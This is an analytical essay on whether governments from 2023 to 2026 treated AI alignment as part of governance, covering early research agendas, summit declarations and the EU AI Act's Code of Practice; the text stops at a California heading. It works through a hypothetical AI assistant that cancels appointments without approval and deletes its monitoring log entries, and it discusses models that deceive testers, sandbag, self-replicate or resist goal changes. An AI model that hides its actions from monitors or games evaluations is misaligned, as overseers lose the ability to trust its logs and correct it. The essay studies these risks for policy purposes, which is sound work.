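# Did governments come to treat AI alignment as part of AI governance? The 2018–2020 framing against the policy record of 2023–2026

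## What did the framing of 2018–2020 claim, and how can it be tested?

AI alignment is the technical work of making an AI system reliably act as its developers or users intend. AI governance means the norms, policies and institutions through which people make decisions about AI. Between 2018 and 2020, some researchers on AI risk described alignment as one subproblem within the larger problem of governing AI. From 2023, governments took up the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They held summits, set up testing institutes, passed laws and paid for research. Whether they also took on alignment depends a good deal on what the earlier researchers meant, and those researchers did not all mean the same thing.

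For example, a doctor's surgery might buy an AI assistant and tell it to shorten the waiting list, and the assistant might do so by cancelling the appointments of the patients who have waited longest. It would have followed the instruction literally without doing what the practice manager wanted. Getting it to pursue what she wanted is an alignment problem. Governance covers the decisions around the software, including whether a surgery may use AI for this job at all, what the vendor must test before the sale, who reads the results, who can order a shutdown, and who pays if a patient is harmed. Either can go well while the other goes badly. A surgery could use a perfectly obedient assistant to get rid of its expensive patients, and a strict regulator could oversee assistants that no engineer knows how to make obedient.

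### The 2018 agenda, read twice

Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) is a research agenda of about fifty pages for a field that barely existed at the time. Dafoe was a social scientist at Oxford and the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. His agenda defines the field as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". He wrote it for readers who put extreme risks first and warned them that it was neither comprehensive nor authoritative. It would therefore be unfair to rely on every phrase, but a few are central to the argument.

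Dafoe lists four sources of catastrophe. Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make a totalitarian state very hard to dislodge. AI could upset the military balance and lead to a war between great powers, possibly a nuclear one. Developers could build broadly superhuman systems that are "not fully aligned with human values", possibly causing human extinction. Competition could gradually push everyone to give up anything they value that does not help them compete. Dafoe gives misalignment the same standing as war and tyranny. He treats all four as externalities, or harms to people other than those who cause them, and calls building the right institutions "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with them. Without such institutions, he thinks, it may take a technical miracle to come through safely.

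Read literally, that puts alignment inside governance. But institutions do not write code, so it is unclear how a treaty or an agency could be *sufficient* for an engineering problem. Dafoe explains this much later, where he discusses races between developers. Safety work takes time and money, and a developer who fears losing the race will skimp on both. He suggests that alignment may mainly need "a high degree of caution prior to deploying advanced powerful systems", and competition reduces that caution. On this account, institutions would bring about alignment by making developers more cautious.

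The second link looks weaker than the first, because caution does not guarantee that anyone finds a method that works. But a cautious developer who cannot solve the problem can still avert the catastrophe by declining to deploy. The claim can therefore hold even if the prospects for a technical solution are fairly poor, though in that case it requires somebody with the power to make developers wait.

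Other parts of the agenda also suggest that alignment belongs within AI governance. Dafoe divides the field into three clusters: the technical landscape, which includes AI safety and the forecasting of AI progress, AI politics, and ideal governance. He also asks for governance institutions capable of "ensuring safety from non-aligned AI". He thinks this may require either central control over AI development or extensive surveillance of AI projects combined with the ability to shut them down readily. The following year, in slides for a talk, Dafoe (2019) listed alignment eighth of nine items under the heading "Politics of Algorithms", between security and innovation, in a longer catalogue of political challenges. This plainly places alignment within governance, although the slide only lists headings and gives no reasons.

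The introduction to the same agenda supports the other reading. Dafoe describes governance there as "often paired with AI safety". Safety deals with the technical questions of how people build AI, while governance deals with the institutions and contexts in which they build and use it. Governance tries to ensure that the builders have the right goals and incentives, and enough time, training and resources. Footnote 56 goes further and allows the two terms to serve as "exclusive (and exhaustive) categories" for the work that beneficial AI needs. If they are exclusive, no piece of work belongs to both, so alignment research, as safety work, cannot be part of governance.

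The footnote also offers a way to reconcile the two, because Dafoe explains there that he summarises only the aspects of safety that matter for governance. The "technical landscape" therefore consists of knowledge *about* alignment: how hard it is, what it costs, and whether an outsider can tell a safe system from an unsafe one. He compares the whole field to planning a new city, where the technical cluster covers things such as the price and strength of steel, which planners need to know even though they do not make steel.

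Dafoe writes that planners would want to know the "safety production function", which maps inputs such as money, talent, computing power and evaluation time to the resulting level of safety. He groups opinions by how much they expect safety to cost. On the easy view, developers can prevent catastrophe for 1 to 10% of the cost of developing the system. On the medium view, it takes 10 to 100%. On the hard view, it takes more than 100%, and the task resembles landing on the moon without a single test launch. Holders of the medium view also disagree about motives. Some think companies already have good reason to build safe systems, and others think a few accidents and lawsuits will give them one. Some expect humanity to muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons, while others expect overconfidence and the pursuit of profit and power to prevail. Dafoe concludes that the steeper the trade-off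 between safety and performance, the more extreme the institutions the world may need.

The agenda probably supports the view that misalignment is one of the problems governance has to deal with, and that the technical research on it belongs to a neighbouring field.

### Three other maps of the same ground

Dafoe (2020) keeps the definition in *AI Governance*, an essay with the same main title, and adds that governance concerns "how decisions are made about AI". He treats building safe superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at thinking) and managing competition between developers as problems that affect each other. They are sometimes substitutes, because calmer competition reduces the burden on safety research and progress in safety makes competition less dangerous. They can also be complements, as when a technique for verifying facts about an AI system could help rival countries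 trust an agreement.

Dafoe uses the word "subproblem" in the essay for the international control of AI, but never for alignment. In a footnote he values governance research and safety research separately, as one would two neighbouring fields. He guesses that about 80% of the value of governance research lies in the people, networks and credibility it builds, and the rest in its findings. In safety research, he thinks the findings account for more of the value, though still less than half. He also makes the importance of alignment depend on the danger one expects. In his view, those who fear a single superintelligent agent should concentrate on the leading laboratories and on safety, while those who see AI as more like steam power or electricity should look to existing social systems. For the second group, alignment is a smaller part of a wider job.

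Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, classified the work differently in a 2019 talk. His diagram divides the aim of making AI go well into three branches, which are making AI aligned, making it competent, and coping with its impacts. Governance has no branch of its own. Some policy work falls under coping with impacts, and the rest falls under alignment, where it helps developers bear the "alignment tax", Christiano's term for the extra burden of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. Some governance is therefore part of alignment, which reverses the framing of alignment as part of governance. The two schemes sort the same work for different purposes, so there is no need to choose between them on the evidence, and "part of" should not be treated as a finding.

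Andrew Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) defines its terms more carefully than any other work in this group. It defines alignment as getting an AI system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants, and governance as identifying and enforcing norms for AI developers and AI systems. Critch also notes a looser use of "alignment", meaning the fit between AI technology as a whole and human values, and remarks that governance in democratic states is more or less about that already. Alignment in this looser sense nearly coincides with governance, so some of the disagreement over which contains the other is about what "alignment" means.

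Critch thought that alignment in the strict sense was not enough, because a world full of systems that each obey their own user could still go badly wrong through the way those systems interact. He scored research areas out of 10 for how much they help prevent extinction-level harm. He gave 1 to preference learning, in which a system learns what people want, and 8 each to interpretability (finding out how a model works inside) and accountability. He admitted that the scores were entirely subjective. The ranking follows from his account of how technical work influences politics.

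Critch uses *governance demand* to mean social or political pressure for AI to produce or avoid some effect on society at large, such as "AI should be fair" or "AI should not lead to human extinction". He thinks technical researchers can help such demands along in three ways. They can anticipate a demand 10 to 30 years ahead and start on the methods it would require. They can legitimise it by publishing methods that work, because legislators rarely impose a duty that looks impossible. Those methods also help developers fulfil it. A company can plausibly reply that nobody could comply when the technique is ten years of research away, but that reply is much harder to sustain when the technique is one year away. Critch also insisted that researchers must not exaggerate how complete their solutions are.

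Critch argues that safety work creates room for institutions, whereas Dafoe argues the reverse. Both can be true, but they imply different orders of events. On Critch's account, laws on alignment should come after the techniques, so a missing law may only mean that the techniques are not ready.

Commenters under Critch's post disputed this. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, pointed out that device makers must already document every step of development and quality assurance, and that a regulator audits these records and can keep the product off the market. He argued that governments could impose the same rules on powerful AI without any new techniques. Daniel Filan objected that many governance demands are unjust or useless, citing regulators who treat newcomers more harshly than established firms. Christiano agreed that better institutions matter enormously but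 doubted that computer scientists were the people to build them. Holtman's point is the most awkward for Critch, because if audits need no technical breakthrough, immature science cannot explain why a government lacks them.

### A claim that no record could refute

One reader of Dafoe's Future of Humanity Institute essay commented that his definition seemed to be "synonymous with the AI risk problem in its entirety", and guessed that he meant all the non-technical work that AI risk calls for. Another commenter called this basically a favourite definition, but conceded that definitions by exclusion are unsatisfying and proposed a longer one about incentives and institutions. The first reader was still not convinced that any positive definition covered the same work.

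The objection is more serious than its mild tone suggests. Whether alignment is part of governance depends here on how governance is defined, so laws, budgets and test results have no bearing on the question. If governance is everything humanity does to navigate the transition to advanced AI, then alignment research is part of it, because the transition can't go well if a misaligned system causes a catastrophe. This would be true whether every government ran a national alignment laboratory or no government had heard of alignment. Under the commenter's narrower definition, alignment falls outside governance because it is technical, again regardless of what governments do.

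Dafoe (2022), a handbook chapter and his third work titled *AI Governance*, still argued for "an expansive ambitious scope". It defined governance as the norms and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI, plus the policy and research efforts to make it go well. The second half of this definition has the difficulty described earlier. The first half is more useful, because one can check which norms and institutions exist and whether they have that effect.

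The claim becomes testable if "states" replaces "humanity" in the definition. The test is then whether governments treated misalignment as a public problem and acted on it. This version is narrower than Dafoe's, since his governance includes the internal rules of companies and the habits of researchers. A poor result for states would show that the framing failed to describe what governments later did, and that the institutions he thought necessary were missing, at least in their public form. It would not show that companies governed themselves badly, or that Dafoe gave bad advice, since good advice is often ignored.

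### Containment, delegation and separation

A state can relate to alignment in three ways. In *containment*, it does the technical work itself or directs it. (Containment here means that alignment is a task within governance, not that an AI system is confined.) In *delegation*, the state sets duties and lets developers choose the method. In *separation*, it treats alignment as outside the scope of policy, much as governments take no interest in how well a chess program plays.

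Aviation is a familiar example of delegation. An aircraft maker designs the wing, and the aviation authority sets the standard for what the finished aircraft must withstand, examines the maker's tests and calculations, and grants or refuses a certificate. The authority employs engineers who understand wings, but it leaves the design to the maker, who is free to use a lighter wing that meets the standard. The strength of wings is still a public matter under this arrangement. Holtman's medical devices fit the same pattern, and so do most of the examples Dafoe uses to explain AI safety: bridges that stay up, brakes that work, and nuclear power stations that do not melt down.

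Dafoe also compares alignment to the problem of making the profit motive serve the public. Legislators try to solve that problem by changing what is profitable and what is punishable, without running the firms themselves. His examples of failure include Volkswagen, which deceived its regulators about emissions. Leaving decisions to firms works only as well as regulators can detect such deception. With AI, regulators may have to detect deception by the system as well as by the company, because Dafoe warns that a sufficiently capable system could model its overseers and game their tests.

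His four designs for an international body cover most of the range from delegation to containment. The mildest is delegation on a world scale, an agency that sets and administers safety standards. He thinks this is feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. A stronger body would verify compliance and authorise states to impose sanctions, and a third, stronger still, could enforce cooperation itself. The fourth is containment, a global development regime with a monopoly on AI. It is named after the Atomic Development Authority, a body in early post-war plans that would have controlled dangerous nuclear materials directly.

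The earlier cost estimates suggest when each relation would make sense, although Dafoe does not make this connection. If alignment adds a few per cent to the cost of a system and customers insist on it, separation does little harm. If alignment is expensive and companies gain by skimping on it, somebody has to impose duties on them. If it costs more than the system itself and a single failure cannot be undone, leaving the method to competing firms is risky, and a government that believed this would want to run the work itself or forbid the system.

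### The five tests

The tests below are listed roughly from least to most demanding for a government. "Evidence of misalignment" means signs that a model pursues something its developers did not intend.

| Test | Counts for the framing | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Did states name misalignment as a public risk? | Officials describe AI acting against its developers' intent as a danger in its own right | Officials write only about misuse, bias, jobs or foreign rivals |
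| Did they require action on it? | A law obliges developers to assess and reduce it, with a penalty for failure | Governments rely on promises, or the law reaches only other risks |
| Did they test for it? | State testers examine what models tend to do unasked | State testers examine only what models can do and how well their protections hold |
| Did they fund research on it? | Public money pays for alignment research on a scale that matters to the field | Companies and private donors pay for nearly all of it |
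| Did they let evidence about it decide what developers train or release? | A public authority stops, delays or sets conditions on a model because of such evidence | Developers alone decide what the evidence means |

Under separation, governments would fail the last four tests, whether or not they made some supportive statements that counted towards the first. Delegation should produce binding duties and some state capacity to check compliance, while companies do most of the technical work. Containment requires state laboratories, or state direction of private ones, as well as public decisions about individual models. The outcome may differ between countries and between ministries in the same country.

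A record of pure delegation would also fit both of Dafoe's readings, so it could not distinguish between them. If governance includes the problem of misalignment, states should impose duties. If governance and safety are a pair, states should supply the incentives and leave the engineering to engineers. Evidence about funding is slightly more useful, because a government that employs its own alignment researchers has crossed the line drawn in footnote 56. Paying for outside research does not settle the question, since Dafoe counts resources among the things that governance should provide.

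A government can easily make a statement without acting on it, so the first test carries the least weight. The usual official term, *loss of control*, is also ambiguous. It refers to the risk that an AI system acts outside human oversight and that people cannot readily correct it. Misalignment can lead to this, but so can carelessness with permissions, and an official who uses the term may have either in mind.

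The absence of a law is ambiguous. Critch would ask whether a technique existed for the law to require, and Holtman would answer that an audit doesn't need one. Comparing this absence with what governments did require at the time partly resolves the ambiguity. If they required companies to write documents and submit to inspection for other severe risks but not for misalignment, immature science is a poor excuse for the omission.

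Testing is the easiest to misread, because three activities are all called safety evaluation. In the surgery example, a *capability evaluation* tests whether the assistant can cancel appointments in bulk. A *safeguard evaluation* tests whether it refuses a stranger who tries to talk it into handing over patient records. A *propensity evaluation* tests whether it cancels appointments without being told to. Only the last tests alignment directly. The other two can matter a great deal to safety, since a model that cannot do something will not do it unasked, but a state could run hundreds of them without learning whether models do what their makers intend.

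The last test is the closest to what Dafoe thought institutions should do, which was to hold developers back until they had been careful enough. It is also the hardest to score, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company delayed a model after a private conversation with officials or delayed it for commercial reasons and mentioned safety in the announcement. A delay should count only if a public authority had the power to impose it or demonstrably brought it about, and if the recorded reason concerns the model's own conduct. If officials hold up a release because criminals might misuse the model, that is AI governance, but it is not evidence that they treated alignment as part of it.

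## How did alignment enter the official language of governments?

The British government wrote about alignment two years before the first AI summit. The third pillar of its 2021 *National AI Strategy*, "Governing AI effectively", deals mostly with ordinary regulatory matters, such as whether to add cross-sector rules and how outside auditors might check AI products. Near page 60, under a heading about risk and long-term development, the government wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do most cognitive work as well as a person can.

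This placement fits the nesting framing well, since misalignment appears in the chapter on governance, a few pages after technical standards. The actions that followed were modest. The Office for AI would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term safety, for instance by evaluating the government's technical expertise. A national research programme with an emphasis on AI theory would support safety, and central government would work with the national security apparatus to consider AI as a top-level security issue. None of these actions required developers to address misalignment. The next paragraph covered deepfakes, misinformation and attacks on infrastructure, which the government described as concerns for the "here and now".

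Counting uses of the word "alignment" would be misleading because governments also use it in other senses. In the same chapter, the Ministry of Defence promised "clear alignment" between its own use of AI and the values and norms of society. In later summit texts, governments align their policies with each other and companies align their risk thresholds with treaties. Only passages about whether AI systems do what people intend are relevant to the first test.

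### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023 the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wrote that frontier AI could create substantial risks through intentional misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

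The sentence describes a problem of control that concerns alignment, but it doesn't specify whose intent counts. In the surgery example, the cancelled appointments would be a problem of this kind, while using the assistant to drop expensive patients would be misuse. The declaration passes the first test because its signatories listed unintended failure as a danger separate from misuse, and added that catastrophic harm could be "either deliberate or unintentional".

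The signatories asked for much less than this might suggest. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure and reduce "potentially harmful capabilities", in particular to prevent misuse and "issues of control". They did not mention alignment or propensities in that sentence. The governments themselves resolved to build shared evidence, testing tools, public expertise and a research network. They also agreed to develop policies suited to their own laws and circumstances, so each country could decide how much to do.

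The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced several texts with quite different wording. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reprints the three that governments agreed on. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, which mentions neither alignment nor loss of control. They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals and supported the new safety institutes. In an annexed statement of intent, they said they wanted an international network to advance the science of AI safety.

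On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Their examples were getting round safeguards, manipulation and deception, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a system copies itself and adjusts to new surroundings without human permission. They acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment of such models or systems". This wording is stronger than Bletchley's because it names misalignment explicitly and calls its prevention necessary, where the earlier text had called only for better understanding and suitable action. The ministers also listed propensities among the things an assessment might consider.

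However, the remedy ministers had in mind was only partly about alignment. They wanted to work with developers on safeguards "such as the capacity for meaningful human oversight". In the surgery, a receptionist might approve every cancellation before it goes out. Patients would keep their appointments as long as the receptionist could keep up and spot the mistakes, but the assistant would still be choosing the wrong appointments to cancel. Oversight is sensible to ask for, partly because alignment may fail, but it does not solve the original engineering problem.

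Brazil, Ireland and China were on the Bletchley list but not the ministers' list. China's absence matters most, because the strongest wording in any of these texts lacked the backing of one of the two leading AI powers.

The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The summary points at the top of the UK government's press release on the outcome, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, mention thresholds for biological and chemical weapons but not misalignment, so someone who read only those points would have thought the Seoul summit was about misuse.

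### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies made separate promises in Seoul, which the policy archive AGORA holds as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, although China did not join the ministers' statement. More organisations had made the commitments by February 2025, according to the UK government's page of the same title.

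The companies did not mention alignment or loss of control. They promised to assess severe risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised to publish a safety framework (a developer's rules for assessing and limiting such risks) before the French summit. In the extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds.

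This promise comes closer to the caution before deployment that Dafoe wanted than anything the governments agreed to. But each company would set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and would judge for itself whether a model had crossed them. A company could treat misalignment as a severe risk or leave it out. Because the commitments were voluntary, they did not create the public duty that delegation requires.

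### Paris and Delhi

France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025. The summit's main text, which Digital Watch reproduced as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), mentions neither alignment nor loss of control. The Brussels Times reported in *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) that China, France and India signed it but the United States and the UK did not.

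The signatories focused on access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. Their practical steps included a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory for AI's energy use and a network of observatories on the labour market. In the one paragraph about safety, they credited Bletchley and Seoul with progress on international cooperation and noted the voluntary commitments. They promised to keep addressing the risks to "information integrity" and working on transparency. The statement contains no thresholds for severe risk, although the Seoul ministers had wanted proposals by then. Officials may have continued that work elsewhere.

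According to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, a UK government spokesperson complained that the declaration said little about global governance, so Britain's absence from the signatories can't be read simply as a retreat from safety. But British vocabulary was changing too, as the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in the same month.

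A year later, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi produced a declaration with far more support. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), posted by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists the United States, China and the UK among its endorsers. IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) that endorsements rose from 88 to 91 within three days.

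The Delhi declaration also mentions neither alignment nor loss of control, and it does not contain the word "safety". In the closest passage, on "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They mostly asked for cooperation on skills, access, science and energy efficiency, through voluntary platforms and guidelines. The declaration is not binding, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

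Companies also made promises in Delhi, which differ sharply from the ones made in Seoul. Nolan reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) that leading developers agreed to publish anonymous statistics about how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. Both commitments are worthwhile, but a model that performs well in Hindi and Swahili could still do things nobody asked for.

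Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that people had discussed loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever". He said the official outcome left it out, along with child safety and national security. Brakel is not a neutral observer, but the published text confirms these omissions. They suggest that misalignment was not singled out, since most of the harder risks were left out too.

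I doubt that the growing number of signatories explains much of the change, although a text for ninety parties does have to avoid more objections than one for thirty.

The Bletchley group already included China, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and the Seoul leaders' declaration left alignment out even though it had only eleven signatories. The choice of host and subject probably mattered more than the number or range of countries. The British called their meeting a safety summit, while the French chose "action" and the Indians "impact". Some policymakers at Delhi told Nolan that the shift from governance to commerce had begun in Paris. The American position may also have mattered. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected centralised oversight in his Delhi speech, although a government can name a risk without accepting oversight of it.

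### What experts wrote with government backing

While the summit texts moved away from the subject, governments continued to sponsor scientific work that dealt with it. The International AI Safety Report began as a product of the summits. In Seoul, ministers took note of its interim version and resolved to work together on later ones. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the 2025 edition, and 33 governments backed it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the next edition, carries a document number from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Governments lent the project their authority, but researchers wrote the reports, and backing a scientific assessment does not commit a state to a policy.

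The 2025 edition was also the model for how *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) organises the field. In April 2025, Singapore had brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes and the EU's AI Office. They contributed as individuals, and the resulting document lists research that experts think should be done.

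Alignment has no heading in the table of contents. The first of three parts, on risk assessment, includes sections on loss of control and on dangerous capabilities and propensities. The second part covers how to develop trustworthy systems, and the third covers how to monitor them and intervene after they are built. The glossary defines alignment as creating or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", so most alignment work falls under the second part.

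That part has three stages, which Song and colleagues borrowed from safety engineering. Developers first specify what the system should do and check that the specification meets people's needs. They then design and build the system, and finally verify that it does what they specified. In the surgery, the specification was "shorten the waiting list". The assistant that cancelled appointments would pass verification, because the list did get shorter. The specification was wrong because it left out the requirement that patients should still see a doctor. A different assistant might have a good specification and fail to follow it. Alignment can go wrong at either point, which helps explain why it does not fit neatly under one heading.

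Song and colleagues also excluded policy research from their scope and described technical solutions as "necessary" but "not sufficient" for AI safety. This is close to the division between safety and governance in Dafoe's footnote. The document is therefore rather awkward evidence for the framing of alignment as part of governance, because the experts treated alignment as engineering and left policy to others, even though a government had convened them.

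The line became less sharp in the next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). It added a fourth part, on making society more resilient when prevention fails, and a guide that sorts the research by policy area. One of the guide's seven areas covers loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development. The others include cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety and consumer protection.

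Under loss of control, the guide calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, since such a model might understate its abilities or conceal misalignment. It also calls for clear red lines and for ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Elsewhere, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe behaviour that undermines control as a major practical challenge to safety testing, and argue that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. Here misalignment appears as a technical problem within an area of policy, roughly as the nesting framing proposed. The contributors included people from the British, Korean and Japanese institutes and from India's electronics ministry, only months after the Delhi declaration had omitted the subject. They insisted, however, that the consensus was "not a policy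 document".

### Is the wording cheap?

A sceptic could say that governments gave up nothing by adopting this language. The declarations created no duties or penalties, and even the more specific promises around them were slow to produce results. According to Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, according to Politico, three of them had not yet given the UK institute that access. If companies could neglect a specific promise for almost six months, a phrase about human intent was unlikely to change their behaviour.

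The EU's AI Act contains wording similar to the phrase, which supports the usual argument that lawmakers later copied it. Copying would be a real effect, because officials who draft laws need terms that other governments already accept. But a law can contain similar wording without obliging anyone to act on it, so the similarity shows only that the phrase was useful to lawmakers.

The later omissions are better evidence that naming misalignment had some drawback for governments. If it had none, the drafters in Paris and Delhi could have repeated the Bletchley sentence, which China, India and France had all accepted. They may have thought it would frighten investors or invite regulation, or they may have associated it with another country's summit. The last explanation is quite likely, and it would mean the omission reflects indifference more than opposition. Either way, support for the wording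 was too weak to keep it in the text once the host changed.

On the first test, governments named misalignment as a public risk. Thirty countries and the EU joined the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement or both. The Seoul ministers went furthest, calling it necessary to prevent misalignment. The United States and China both accepted the weaker Bletchley wording, but China did not join the Seoul statement. More countries joined the next two summit declarations, but neither addressed misalignment. By mid-2026, the most detailed language on misalignment from these meetings was in a research agenda that no government was required to act on.

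## Do the laws require developers to align their models?

The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but none of these laws requires a developer to show that its model does what people intend. Developers must look for severe risks, record what they find and, in the EU, hold back a model whose risks they themselves judge unacceptable. The definitions don't make clear how much these duties require in practice, so it helps to follow one test result through each law.

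Suppose a large developer is testing the model behind the surgery's assistant before release. Its engineers tell the model never to cancel an appointment without the receptionist's approval. In 5 of 100 test runs, the model cancels one anyway, then deletes the entry from the log that the engineers use to monitor it. The patients are invented, so nobody misses an appointment, but the deleted entries are still worrying. The developer will sell the same model to banks and power companies, and if a model hides what it has done, every other check on it becomes less reliable.

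### The EU's recital and its Code

The European Commission's *Recital 110* page shows that the AI Act repeats the Bletchley phrase about alignment with human intent among the risks that international approaches had identified. But a recital only explains why lawmakers passed a law and helps courts interpret it. It creates no duty of its own that a company could breach.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets out the duties of providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. The two most relevant here are to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, including their sources (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). The definition of systemic risk covers risks specific to the most capable models that could do widespread harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society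 as a whole (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). It doesn't mention alignment, so a company could have argued that a few deleted log entries were a quality problem outside the Commission's remit.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) makes that argument much harder to defend. Its Safety and Security chapter tells providers how they can meet Article 55. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups behind it. The Code is optional, but a provider that refuses to sign has the same duty under *Article 55*. The article's second paragraph requires a provider that neither follows the Code nor meets a European harmonised standard to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

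Signatories begin by identifying risks, four of which are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The drafters defined loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They wrote that it may emerge from misalignment with human intent or values, or from deception, power-seeking or resistance to having goals changed. Signatories must also consider a separate list of model propensities as possible sources of risk, and the first on that list is "misalignment with human intent".

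AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that the Code goes beyond what companies were already doing because it requires them to consider certain risks. That seems right, at least compared with the promises made in Seoul. Under the Code, a signatory that finds five deleted log entries has to consider them.

To analyse the risk, signatories must then evaluate the model's propensities as well as its capabilities. They must use methods that reduce the chance of the model deceiving its testers, for instance by underperforming on purpose, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Qualified outside evaluators normally have to run tests too, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. The drafters suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

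In the example, five failures in 100 runs give an observed rate of 5%, but if the runs are independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 11%. It could also be quite different outside the test. The Code requires evaluations to have "external validity", meaning that the results should be a fair guide to behaviour elsewhere. It mentions large enough samples as one sign of sound work but sets no minimum number of runs.

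### Who decides that a risk is acceptable?

The developer then decides whether it can release the model. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory divides each compulsory risk into measurable tiers, leaves a safety margin, and explains why a model below a given tier is acceptable. It must define the tiers by what the model can do, and it "may additionally" take the model's propensities into account.

A developer could base its loss-of-control tiers on whether a model can copy itself to another computer or carry out a long plan unaided. It could then accept the result from the surgery test on the grounds that the model can do neither. That argument has some merit, because a weak model that hides things can do only limited damage. Even so, signatories have to look for misalignment but don't have to set a separate limit on it.

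Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must first take appropriate measures, such as withholding or restricting the model, adding safeguards and repeating the whole assessment. None of the American laws contains such a rule.

The Code does not specify how to fix the model. Its examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, monitoring the model's output, training it to behave differently, and releasing it to a few vetted users first. The developer could monitor the cancellations without changing the model's tendency to hide them, provided it could justify the remaining risk.

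Suppose instead that the engineers retrain the model, and it completes another 100 runs without hiding anything. The true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which might mean 300 hidden cancellations for every 10,000 situations like those tested, across all the surgeries using the assistant. The model may also have learned to recognise the test. The drafters clearly had this kind of problem in mind, because they require signatories to describe the limits of their safeguards and cite, as an example, that training a model on bad behaviour can make later instances harder to spot.

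By the time the model goes on sale, the developer must normally give a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission's rules require the developer to justify its decision to proceed, supply all the evaluation results needed to understand the risks, and attach at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The developer must also include any run that materially affects how the risk should be understood, so it would struggle to leave out the deleted log entries.

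The developer must also explain how it intends the model to behave, including which instructions should take priority when they conflict. Officials can compare this explanation with the test results to see whether the model behaves as the developer intended, which is alignment in the sense used here. The public sees at most a summary, which developers publish only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

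The five runs would probably not count as a serious incident, because nobody was harmed. They might count as a "near miss", which the Code defines as a serious incident that could have happened but did not. A near miss has no reporting deadline of its own, though it can oblige a developer to reassess its framework or update its report. If the model had really copied its own weights out of the company's secure storage, the developer would have had five days to send an initial report.

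### What the Commission can do

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. From 2 August 2026, it can request information, demand access to a model, and recall it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under Article 101 of the Act, it can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

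The Commission does not appear to have publicly fined a frontier developer or recalled a model by early October 2026. Two months is too short to conclude much from this, especially as officials would normally request documents before taking either step, and such requests need not become public. Nobody yet knows whether the Commission would reject a developer's view of what is acceptable. If it never does, Measure 4.2 will in effect only require companies to follow their own judgement.

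### California: evading control and hiding it

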